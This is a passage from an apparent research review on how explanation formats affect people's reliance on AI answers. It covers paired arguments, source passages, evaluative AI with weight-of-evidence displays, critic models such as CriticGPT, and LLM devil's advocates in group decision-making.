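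The "explain-top-1" display gave reasons only for the AI's answer. For a review, it highlighted the words that counted most towards that answer. The "explain-top-2" display also highlighted, in a second color, the evidence for the AI's next most likely answer. If a review opened with praise and closed with a complaint, a reader who saw only the praise highlighted could stop there, so explain-top-2 marked the complaint too. For the law questions, one of the researchers wrote short arguments for the answer choices because no automatic method could produce decent ones.

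Accuracy with the two displays didn't differ significantly on any of the three tasks (p = 0.40, 0.42 and 0.68). Explaining only the AI's answer gave better results when the AI was right and worse results when it was wrong. Neither display clearly beat showing the recommendation and confidence score without an explanation. On beer reviews, people were 89% accurate with no explanation and 88% accurate with the one-sided highlights.

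Bansal and colleagues then tried to combine the advantages of both by showing the second explanation only when the AI was unsure. They set the cut-off at the AI's median confidence, about 89%, so that half of the 50 reviews got highlights for both sides. Seven of the AI's eight mistakes fell in the less confident half. People agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

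The break-even calculation may explain why. If the figures from the fact-checking experiment carry over to reviews, a second explanation lowers accuracy whenever the AI is right more than 60% of the time. Even in the less confident half, the AI was right on 18 of 25 reviews, or 72%. A confidence score would have to pick out a much less accurate set of answers for the second explanation to help. The researchers suggest that the second explanation made people suspicious of the AI without helping them make the right decision, which fits the nearly equal separations in the experiment by Si and colleagues.

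Their participants had two advantages that most people checking an AI answer lack. They could read the whole review, and they learned after every item whether they had been right, which helped them work out how far to trust the AI. Some reported following it only when its confidence was above a level they had settled on.

### Tests with newer models

In the closest later test, Palod and colleagues used hard exam problems instead of Wikipedia claims. The first section gives their results for one-sided explanations. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, answered the problems, and DeepSeek V3 wrote the case for and against each answer. The participants were high school graduates who could follow the physics or chemistry but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Unlike the readers in 2023, they saw the AI's answer above the two arguments.

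With both arguments, people accepted 67.7% of the right answers and 46.9% of the wrong ones, compared with 74.0% and 58.0% with the one-sided explanation. The pair again reduced acceptance of both right and wrong answers, by 6.3 and 11.1 percentage points. The same calculation puts the break-even point at about 64%, close to the 60% from the older experiment. The researchers had arranged for the AI to be right exactly half the time, which is below the break-even point, so overall accuracy was a little higher with the pair (60.4%) than with the one-sided explanation (58.3%). If the AI had solved 80% of the problems and people had responded in the same way, accuracy would have been higher with the one-sided explanation.

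Palod and colleagues conclude that the pair of explanations is the only format that improves people's ability to tell right answers from wrong. People who saw no explanation accepted fewer right answers and more wrong ones than those who saw the pair, which supports this conclusion. But people who read the model's full reasoning trace (the long working-out it produces before answering) judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same share as those who saw the pair. They accepted 75.0% of the right answers and 54.0% of the wrong ones, a separation of 0.57, compared with 0.54 for the pair. With such small groups and only eight problems per person, none of these differences is large enough to rule out chance.

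The pair seemed to help most when participants were checking answers to problems they thought they might solve given time. Accuracy on these was 64.0% with the pair and 47.4% with the bare answer. For problems they said they couldn't solve, it was 56.7% and 46.7%. People nevertheless preferred the one-sided explanation, calling it helpful for understanding the AI's answer 83.0% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the pair. Bansal and colleagues had similarly found that the two-sided highlights got some of the lowest ratings for usefulness. A company that chose its format by asking users what they liked would probably choose the one-sided explanation.

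The same pattern appeared with GPT-4 in a setting closer to everyday use. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult two-option questions on which the model was right 75% of the time, and let them discuss each question with it. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers. This improved their accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, but not overall. At 75% model accuracy, the two break-even estimates would predict no gain or a small loss.

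### Passages, links and contradictions

If the aim is to help people catch errors, an opposing argument needs to be compared with simpler aids. Kim and colleagues found that links to sources changed which answers people trusted on everyday factual questions. When a bare answer came with links, people agreed with 73.4% of the right answers and 68.2% of the wrong ones, whereas without links they agreed more often with the wrong ones. With both links and an explanation, the figures were 79.9% and 76.9%.

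When the AI was wrong, people who opened at least one link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but opened none. Those who opened links also took about twice as long. The links may not account for the whole difference, because careful people may be more likely to click. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. The linked pages in this experiment were mostly accurate and relevant, which isn't guaranteed elsewhere.

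Contradictions inside an explanation had an effect of similar size. People agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and with 69.7% when it contradicted itself. None of the 12 explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so in this set a contradiction was a reliable sign of error. Two opposing texts contradict each other whether the claim is true or false, so that contradiction is not a sign of error, and readers can judge the claim only by the quality of the two sides.

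Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared passages with explanations on a task that resembles office work. The 162 participants checked facts, such as where a study took place or what it found, that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were plausible falsehoods that the researchers had asked a model to write. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw a model's explanation of the answer.

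| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The last two rows can be calculated from the accuracy and acceptance figures if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The difference in catching errors was large and statistically significant, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. People who read explanations missed more than half of the wrong answers and were just as confident as the other participants.

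The researchers in this experiment told the model to justify whatever answer it received. For some wrong answers it instead explained why the answer was incorrect, and the researchers kept those explanations in. Purely one-sided explanations might have hidden even more errors. The harm was mostly in longer answers, such as a summary of an article's main finding. The three groups were about equally accurate on short answers, such as the location of a study. Irons and colleagues suggest next testing explanations that argue both for and against an answer.

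The same break-even calculation puts these aids on one scale. In each row, the comparison is with a one-sided explanation in the same experiment.

| Shown instead of a one-sided explanation | Right answers lost | Errors caught in addition | More accurate if the AI is right less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired texts, Wikipedia claims | 14 points | 21 points | 60% of the time |
| Paired texts, exam problems | 6 | 11 | 64% |
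| Ten passages, Wikipedia claims | 8 | 19 | 70% |
| Three paragraphs, news articles | 14 | 40 | 74% |
| Links under a bare answer, everyday questions | 5 | 15 | 75% |
| Full article, news articles | 7 | 33 | 82% |

The tasks and participants differ too much for small gaps between rows to be meaningful, but every form of source material did better than paired texts did in either test. The experiment on Wikipedia claims allows a direct comparison. There, the paired texts would beat the passages on accuracy only if the AI were right less than a quarter of the time. Their remaining advantage is that they are shorter, but a good selection of passages can probably remove most of that advantage, since people took only about eight seconds longer with the three-paragraph display than with an explanation.

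Studies that showed people an explanation and the evidence together had conflicting results. Si and colleagues found that adding the one-sided explanation to the passages lowered people's accuracy on ChatGPT's errors from 54% to 43%. In *Show me the evidence*, by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), 208 people each checked an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites and could click to see two evidence documents. As described in the first section, they gave the evidence the most weight, whether the AI was right or wrong, sure or unsure. According to the summary of this experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, explanations did not increase overreliance.

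The difference may come from the question people had to answer. In a trial run, Warren and colleagues noticed that people who had to call a claim true or false often read the evidence and ignored the AI. So they had people choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, with a limit of five minutes per claim. This let doubtful readers choose more research, an option the true-or-false choice of 2023 did not include. Two documents are also easier to read through than ten paragraphs.

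Source material can help only where a document settles the question. No document contains the answer to a new physics problem, so a person checking a proposed answer has to rely on the reasoning itself or on someone who argues against it.

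## Evidence for and against every option, with no recommendation

A doctor examining a skin lesion usually has several diagnoses to consider and no document that settles which is right. In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that AI systems for such decisions should not normally recommend an answer. Instead, the person picks an option to consider, called a hypothesis, and the system shows the evidence for and against it. They can repeat this for other options before deciding. Miller calls this evaluative AI.

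His example is a screen for diagnosing skin lesions. The system highlights three of the seven possible diagnoses as likely. A doctor who selects one of them, basal cell carcinoma, sees that the lesion's position on the back, its color, its scarring and its occasional bleeding support that diagnosis. Its asymmetric shape, its itchiness and a recent change of color count against it. The doctor weighs these points together with their own knowledge and makes the diagnosis.

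For paired written explanations, a model is instructed to write an argument for each side. The displays researchers have built for evaluative AI instead show how much weight a single model gives each feature of the case, so if that model is wrong, the evidence on both sides can be wrong too.

### The argument from how people decide

Miller describes two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you which decision is right and justifies it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the points for and against it. In a survey during one of Miller's talks, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. This is weak evidence about software, because people who used two-sided displays in the experiments by Palod and colleagues and by Bansal and colleagues rated them relatively low.

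The main argument comes from research on reasoning. A doctor who sees an odd symptom thinks of diseases that could cause it and judges how well each one fits, which the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abductive reasoning. If a tool gives a recommendation with an explanation, the doctor has to judge whether the system had good reasons for its output. Miller argues that a tool should instead help the doctor think of possible diseases and compare them, since the doctor has to decide among them.

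Miller also draws on data/frame theory, which Gary Klein and colleagues developed from studies of expert decision makers. In their account, experts use intuition to narrow the options to a few, then look for evidence on each in turn. Good decision makers look for evidence against an option as well as for it. Miller worries that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option before they have done any of this, so he wants them to choose which options to examine.

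Miller cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthesiologists by Rudolph. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it. This supports showing people the evidence against their own hypothesis more than it supports giving them a balanced review of all the options.

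Miller limits the proposal to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. He accepts that using it will probably take more mental effort than following a recommendation, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. But he argues that people will engage more with a tool that they control and that fits how they already think.

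### Weight of evidence

To build such a tool, designers need a way to turn a model's calculations into points for and against each option. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of how much more likely a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a hypothesis *h* and a feature *x*:

weight of evidence = log [ P(*x* if *h* is true) / P(*x* if *h* is false) ]

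Statisticians call the fraction inside the brackets the likelihood ratio. If it is above 1, the weight is positive and the feature supports the hypothesis. If it is below 1, the weight is negative and the feature counts against it. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the hypothesis after seeing the feature are the odds before multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so:

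log odds after = log odds before + weight of evidence

Suppose a house's price is low, medium or high, and each is equally likely at the start. The odds that it is medium are then 1 to 2. Suppose also that 30% of medium-priced houses have this house's score for construction quality, compared with 10% of other houses. The likelihood ratio is then 3. The table adds two more features. Its weights are natural logarithms, and each block represents 0.1.

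| Feature | Likelihood ratio | Weight | Against "medium" | For "medium" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction quality | 3 | +1.10 | | ■■■■■■■■■■■ |
| House age | 1/3 | −1.10 | ■■■■■■■■■■■ | |
| Location | 2 | +0.69 | | ■■■■■■■ |

The first two features cancel out, because 3 × 1/3 = 1. The third doubles the odds from 1:2 to 1:1, so the chance that the price is medium rises from 33% to 50%. Adding the logarithms gives the same result, because −0.69 + 1.10 − 1.10 + 0.69 = 0, and log odds of zero mean even odds. The person would see two bars in favor of "medium" and one against, and would need to look at the bars for "low" and "high" to compare the alternatives.

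The bars show how much the evidence shifts the odds, but not the starting odds. If the hypothesis were a disease that affects one patient in 100, the same three bars would raise its odds from 1:99 to 2:99, a probability of about 2%. An option can therefore have mostly favorable bars and still be very unlikely. Le and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment by training the model on equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-priced houses, but diseases are not equally common.

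Adding up the bars also requires assuming that the features are independent of each other once the price class is known. Le and colleagues made this assumption by using a naive Bayes classifier, a simple type of model. Suppose that in this town the better-built houses are all in the better locations, so location adds no information beyond construction quality. The weight for location should then be zero, and the chance of a medium price should stay at 33%. The naive sum counts the same information twice and gives 50%.

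With three options, adding the bars can also understate the evidence. If no low-priced house has a certain construction score, and no high-priced house is in a certain location, a house with both must be medium-priced. Yet each feature's bar may be short, because that feature alone rules out only one of the two alternatives. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing evaluative AI on argument graphs, which, unlike a sum, can represent one point undermining another.

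People also make the mistake of treating related evidence as independent. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists treated their own information and an AI's prediction as statistically independent. A radiologist who notices a shadow on a scan, then reads an AI prediction based on the same shadow, may count it twice. The radiologists also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and on average the predictions did not improve their performance. Someone who reads a house's features and then the bars for those features could also count the same evidence twice.

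### The house-price experiment

Le and colleagues tested evaluative AI with 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Participants saw six features of each house and divided 100 points between the three prices according to how likely they thought each one was. One group saw the AI's prediction and the bars for it. Another saw the same bars without the prediction, so they had to work out which price the bars referred to. A third group could select each price from a list and see its bars, also without a prediction. The AI was wrong about six of the 12 houses, and participants did not know its error rate.

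| | Prediction and its bars | Bars for the hidden prediction | Bars for every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Overreliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Underreliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Total time in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Overreliance fell by about 20 points in both groups, apparently because the prediction was hidden. But when the hidden prediction was right, people who saw only its bars chose a different price 41% of the time. The rate was 24% among people who saw bars for every price, presumably because they could compare the options.

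Hiding the answer had worked better in an earlier nutrition experiment by Gajos and Mamykina. According to the summary in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), people who saw only an explanation learned more than people without AI, but people who received a recommendation after deciding did not. Le and colleagues suggest that the explanations in that experiment pointed more directly to the answer.

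Bars for every price seem to have helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones, while the second text in the 2023 fact-checking experiment hardly helped. People who saw the prediction agreed with 82% of the right ones and 74% of the wrong ones, a separation of 0.28 on the measure from the previous section. With bars for every price, people's choices matched 76% of the right predictions and 53% of the wrong ones, a separation of 0.61. The researchers chose the 12 houses, and a different set could give a different result.

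The improvement in the Brier score was statistically significant but small. Le and colleagues calculated the score from the points that people put on the price they thought most likely. Someone who always put 50 points on that price would have scored 0.25 regardless of the true prices, better than the average in any of the three groups. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether any of these displays was better than no AI help.

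The instructions may have made people do worse. Participants learned that construction quality, age and location matter more than the kitchen, fireplaces and air conditioning, because the last three are easier to fix. Le and colleagues intend people to adjust the weights like this, as when a doctor ignores a bar that reflects dense hair around a mole. That makes sense when the person has information that the model lacks. But the bar for fireplaces already reflects how well fireplaces distinguish the price classes in the data, however easy they are to fix.

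People who saw bars for every price did not report feeling more in control than people who saw a prediction, contrary to what Miller's argument would suggest. Each participant used only one display, though, so they had nothing to compare it with.

In a follow-up, another 95 people judged the same houses and explained their choices. Those who saw bars for every price mentioned the evidence more often than the other groups did, and some noticed when two prices had equally good support. One wrote that "both medium or low could be viable". But for one house whose price was high, every bar favored a medium price, with strong evidence against a high one, and everyone who saw those bars wrongly chose medium.

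For that house, the display gave no real case for the right answer, because all the bars came from the model that had made the mistake. Anyone could also work out the hidden recommendation, right or wrong, by adding up the bars, since the model predicts the price with the largest total weight when the classes are equally common.

### The income experiment

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four real people earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age, education and health. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates. The four cases were drawn at random from a set of 20, and the AI was right in 15 of those 20.

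The evidence came from SHAP, a method that divides a model's output into the contributions of individual characteristics. Because there were only two options, evidence against an income above the median was also evidence for one below it. Participants saw the contributions as bars, with a text version written by GPT-4o underneath. The five groups differed in what they saw and when.

| Group | People | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
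|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence shown at once | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score between the groups were not statistically significant. The evaluative AI group had the worst average, not much better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The AI alone scored 0.178, and only the group shown just its recommendation had a better average. The three groups shown evidence were significantly slower than the two that weren't, but they did not report more mental effort.

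In the evaluative AI group, people had to click one button for the points in favor and another for the points against. Only 57 of the 91 opened the evidence in every round. Kornowicz suggests that some of the others may have distrusted the AI or decided the evidence was not worth the time. Most people who opened one side opened the other within a few seconds, so few seem to have looked only for support for one answer.

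The evidence was also hard to work through. One example lists nine characteristics that count against a high income, such as being young and having no degree, and eight that count in favor, such as being male and being tall. It treats the same person as divorced in one paragraph and married in the other. To estimate a probability, a reader has to weigh all 17 points, several of which have almost no effect.

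People with AI help also wrote less about the person they were judging. When asked how they had decided, 92% of those without AI named at least one of the person's characteristics, compared with 55% of the evaluative AI group. Kornowicz sees this as a sign that people handed part of the thinking to the AI, which Miller hoped to prevent. But some may have described the AI's arguments instead of listing characteristics.

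### Why the two results differ

The results are more similar than they look. The comparison by Le and colleagues is closest to the one between the two income groups that saw evidence at once, one with a recommendation and one without. Leaving out the recommendation improved the average Brier score by 0.016 for income and 0.023 for house prices. Both experiments calculated the score from people's stated probabilities, but one task had three options and the other had two, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The income groups had 64 and 81 people, so a difference of 0.016 or even 0.023 between them could easily be due to chance.

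Kornowicz used only four tasks because Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions. Having so few tasks makes chance differences more likely, since one confident mistake can ruin a score based on four estimates. Individual scores also varied more than they did with 12 houses.

As with paired texts, how often the AI was wrong probably matters most. It was wrong about half of the houses but only a quarter of the income cases. If people had responded the same way to a house-price model that was right 75% of the time, showing bars for every price would have lost 5.0 right answers in every 100 and prevented 5.1 wrong ones. Even this is optimistic, because there were three prices, and someone who avoids the AI's wrong answer can still choose the other wrong one. The house-price results therefore suggest little or no gain at 75% accuracy.

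The times differ because all three house-price groups saw bars, so they had evidence to read, whereas two of the income groups had none. Among the income groups that saw evidence at once, leaving out the recommendation made almost no difference to the time. In both experiments, reading the evidence seems to take time, but hiding the recommendation does not add to it.

Showing evidence only on request may have hurt. The evaluative AI group, which had to request evidence, had an average score of 0.230 (lower is better), while the group that saw the same evidence at once averaged 0.185. People who had to request evidence could skip it. In the house-price experiment, according to Kornowicz, the bars for "low" were on the screen from the start, so nobody could skip the evidence entirely. But skipping alone can't explain the worse result, because people who skip the evidence should do about as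 well as people without AI, who scored 0.200. Chance probably accounts for part of it.

The effect of the written arguments is less clear. Kornowicz added them because people in a trial run had not understood the bar charts well. The arguments may have made the evidence easier to understand, but they also gave people more to read when there were already 20 characteristics, compared with six for the houses. No group saw the bar charts without the arguments, so the experiment can't separate these effects.

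Neither experiment required people to state a hypothesis before they saw evidence. The group with buttons in the income experiment could have formed a view first but wasn't asked to. Rudolph's most successful trainees committed to a diagnosis and then tried to disprove it, a sequence that is largely untested with AI evidence.

### Word puzzles, trauma care and medical images

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) examined how much evidence people require before they say yes. In the study, 290 people in the UK saw sets of 16 words, some of them misleading clues, and judged whether a particular theme was present. Some participants had no AI, some saw a recommendation in one of three formats, and some explored the evidence without a recommendation. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time.

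The groups' Brier scores did not differ significantly. People took 48.5 seconds per puzzle when they explored the evidence without a recommendation, compared with 28.9 seconds when they saw only a recommendation. Benk and Miller focused on how the groups differed in their threshold for saying that a theme was present, which they measured with signal detection theory. A recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19 compared with no AI, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Letting people explore alternatives alongside a recommendation still lowered it by 0.21. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, a drop too small to rule out chance.

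Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias", because an investigator with a lower threshold will accuse more innocent people. The same investigator will also miss fewer guilty ones. Participants without AI had a threshold of about 1.16, where zero means no leaning towards yes or no, so they were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. The lower thresholds of participants with AI were closer to neutral, which is not obviously worse. The paper compares each group's threshold only with that of the group without AI. The thresholds for a bare recommendation and for evidence alone differed by 0.10, which could be chance, since each estimate had a standard error of 0.06. People who knew more about such puzzles were better at solving them, but their thresholds were no different.

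Tests with professionals are rare. Mastrianni and colleagues asked 35 doctors and other trauma staff to decide whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. For each case, the staff heard a spoken report lasting about a minute and a half and had to decide no later than 30 seconds after it ended. In some cases a display showed the patient's vital signs and examination findings together, and in others it also gave recommendations at the end, a quarter of which were wrong.

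With information and recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone they were 1.26 times as high (0.79 to 1.98), which could be chance. The two displays did not differ significantly. It is unclear how much the recommendations contributed, because in about a third of the decisions that came with one, people had moved on before it appeared, and the researchers found no difference in accuracy between decisions with right and wrong recommendations. The information was not sorted into points for and against, and Miller does not propose evaluative AI for emergencies, so the study tests his idea only indirectly.

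*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2025) reports an 18-month study at a Norwegian hospital of the development of a system that predicts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers' explanations of the model's inner workings did not satisfy the clinicians, but a simple graph of the prediction did, because they could check it against their own assessment. The clinicians saw predictions for nine infants, always after they had decided on treatment. This fits Miller's view that experts want to test their own judgement, but the system did give a prediction, and the study was about trust, not accuracy.

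For medical images, the first difficulty is finding features that a doctor can interpret. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for the same seven skin diagnoses as in Miller's example. The tool finds visual patterns in a photograph of a lesion and calculates how strongly each one counts for or against the diagnosis the user selects. On 140 test images, the best version was about as accurate as the ordinary image classifier it was based on, scoring 80.6 compared with 80.3 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

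That version labels its patterns only "Feature 1" to "Feature 8". For each one, the doctor sees the relevant area marked on the photograph and five examples from other images, and has to work out what they have in common. Another version uses medical terms such as "irregular streaks", but it needs images that experts have labelled with those terms, and it scored slightly lower, at 79.5. These scores measure how well the models classify lesions. The researchers did not test whether doctors make better diagnoses with either version.

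## An answer followed by a critique or a counterargument

Evaluative AI withholds the system's answer so that people weigh the options themselves. Designers can instead show the answer and follow it with a critique or counterargument. People get a recommendation and a reason to doubt it, and they have less to read than a full case for every option.

There are different ways to challenge an answer. A critic model looks for specific faults, such as a wrong date or a line of code that crashes, and ideally reports nothing if it finds none. A devil's advocate argues against the answer however good it is. A selective counterargument appears only when a system predicts that it will help, for example because the person has come to trust the AI too much.

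These mechanisms differ in how much a person can learn just from seeing that an objection was made. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a critic objects to 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones. An answer then has a 20% chance of being wrong before the person knows whether the critic objected, and a 65% chance (15 of 23) if it did, so even someone who can't follow the objection should become more doubtful. A devil's advocate objects to all 100 answers, so a person learns nothing from an objection until they judge its content.

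A critic's objections are less likely to identify real errors as the AI improves. If the AI gets 95 out of 100 answers right and the critic objects at the same rates, it raises about 4 objections to wrong answers and 9 or 10 to right ones, so only 28% of its objections identify real errors. To get back to 65%, the critic would have to object to about 2% of right answers instead of 10%.

### Training a model to find faults

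The early work on critic models came from OpenAI. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to imitate human-written critiques of text summaries. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people who worked without them. The critiques also helped people find flaws in summaries that humans had deliberately written to mislead. However, the number of flaws found doesn't show how often a critique turned someone against a good summary.

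Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. But Saunders and colleagues compared models' ability to recognise a bad answer with their ability to describe the fault, and found signs that even large models detected flaws they did not mention. An answer may therefore be flawed even when a model's critique identifies no problems.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from summaries to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4. To train it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had just discovered it. Models then wrote critiques of the altered code, and contractors compared the critiques, considering whether each one caught the planted bug and whether it reported problems that did not exist. The researchers trained a second model to predict these ratings and used its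 predictions as the reward for training the critic.

CriticGPT caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. It also found errors in hundreds of ChatGPT answers that people had earlier rated flawless. But it invented bugs too. The researchers could make it list more problems, but then it reported more imaginary bugs along with more real ones.

Pairing the critic with a person improved that trade-off. Contractors who used CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer invented ones. In direct comparisons, a second contractor preferred an assisted person's critique to an unassisted person's more than 60% of the time. The people seem to have helped mainly by throwing out false alarms. This is easier with code, because a programmer can often test an alleged bug by running the program, while someone told that a source on Monica's car is unreliable has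 no similar way to check.

These figures are out of date because newer models write better critiques than GPT-4 did, but every critic still needs some threshold for reporting a doubt. A critic also needs access to the information that would reveal a fault. In *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025) propose that language models should challenge the explanations of other AI systems instead of rewriting them in friendlier prose. One of their sample prompts has the model warn that two explanation methods disagree about which feature mattered most, and another has it warn that reducing a feature by 10% would reverse the prediction. The first warning requires the output of both methods, and the second requires rerunning the system with the reduced value. A language model without that access could still write either warning, but it would be inventing the fault. The paper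 reports no experiment.

### Criticism of the person's own reasoning

A critique can also address the person's own thinking. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two AI assistants on a simulated trading platform, where 21 people put together a portfolio of investment funds for an imaginary, cautious 40-year-old. One assistant recommended funds. The other asked people to write down what they planned to buy or sell and why, then returned their text with feedback in bold next to the reasoning it concerned.

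People made slightly better decisions with the feedback, and it fitted more easily into their own thinking. The recommendations took less mental effort and gave them more new ideas. About half preferred each assistant. With only 21 people, the difference in results is weak evidence. But Rudolph's most successful trainee anaesthesiologists followed the same sequence, with a view first and criticism second. The approach is limited because someone with no idea what to buy has no reasoning to criticise.

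Reicherts and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ma and colleagues on a simple text-classification task. One AI recommended an answer, another listed the features for and against each answer, and a third listed only the features against the person's preferred answer. Each approach had advantages and drawbacks, and none was best throughout.

### Devil's advocates in groups

Groups used devil's advocates long before language models existed. One member argues against the view the group favors, whether or not they share it, so that the others have to defend their reasons. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, summarize research in which this practice led groups to re-examine their assumptions more often and make better decisions, especially when the advocate asked open questions instead of stating an opinion.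 According to the same research, the practice has two weaknesses. Dissent is most powerful when the dissenter believes it, and sincere dissent is hard to imitate. People who play the role may also worry about whether the group will accept them.

A language model avoids the second problem because it has no standing in the group to lose. It may still have the first, since a model told to disagree is also playing a role.

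Chiang and colleagues tested four such advocates, all based on GPT-3.5, with 350 people in 120 groups of two or three. The groups judged whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member first made a prediction alone and then saw one from an AI model called RiskComp. The group discussed the case by text chat, and the majority decided. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few prior crimes out of RiskComp's training data. In the experiment, RiskComp was right on only 37.5% of the cases with such defendants, compared with 62.5% of the other cases.

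The advocates argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the majority's initial view. The static versions posted three short criticisms at the start and nothing afterward. The interactive versions checked every message and replied with a challenge to the reasoning when a message argued for the position they opposed.

Of the four advocates, only the interactive one that argued against RiskComp significantly raised accuracy. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which for right-or-wrong decisions is at most roughly seven percentage points. Its p-value of 0.047 would not remain significant after correcting for four tests. None of the advocates significantly reduced agreement with RiskComp's wrong predictions. The cases also favored arguing against the AI, since RiskComp was right on about 56% of them, below the break-even points calculated earlier for paired texts.

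The gain came mostly from defendants like those RiskComp had been trained on, not from those it handled badly. Chiang and colleagues point out that the advocate had only RiskComp's prediction and no information about its training data. One static advocate's output included the right question, "Is the RiskComp model biased against Black defendants?", but the advocate had no evidence to answer it. A critic that could inspect the training data might have reported the fault.

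The more accurate groups did not feel more successful. Members who used the interactive advocate that argued against RiskComp gave their own performance the lowest average rating of any group. They also found their teammates' information less precise and less useful than people without an advocate did, and their discussions were about 200 words longer. Some groups lost patience with advocates that repeated themselves or kept asking about facts missing from the defendant's file, and one member wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own".

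A newer system sends a group several kinds of message during its discussion, and it plays devil's advocate when the members seem to be agreeing too fast. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information that the others lacked, and the group had to combine it to identify the best candidate. The AI did not recommend a candidate, so there was no AI answer to argue against. After new messages arrived, GPT-5 scored from 0 to 100 how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate. It then sent the highest-scoring kind of message if the score was above 70. GPT-5 was not told which candidate was best.

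Groups helped by the model agreed on the best candidate 56.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% of groups without help. The result was the same whether the model wrote to everyone or privately to each member. Most people received both a summary and a devil's advocate message, so the experiment can't show how much the devil's advocate message contributed. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with help were far more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may therefore come from groups that would otherwise have split two to one in favor of the best candidate.

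### Speaking for the person in the minority

An AI can also voice an objection that a group member is afraid to make. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) describes a system that presents such a member's view as its own. In related experiments in South Korea, groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" decided on a promotion and a contractor. The researchers gave the seniors reasons to prefer the safe option and the juniors reasons to prefer a bold one, and told everyone that the seniors would decide the junior's bonus.

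In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the AI posted its own counterargument after about every eight messages. The 12 groups became more satisfied with their discussions and decisions, but psychological safety, meaning how safe people felt disagreeing, did not change significantly. One junior said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion".

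Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, added a private channel through which the junior could send the AI an objection. The AI reworded the objection and posted it as its own among its other counterarguments, so that nobody could tell where it came from. The researchers expected this anonymity to make juniors feel safer, but it made them feel less safe.

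| Condition | Juniors' psychological safety (1 to 7) | Juniors' feeling of being marginalised (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.25 | 3.46 |
| AI's own counterarguments | 4.08 | 2.92 |
| AI also posts the junior's objections | 3.17 | 4.42 |

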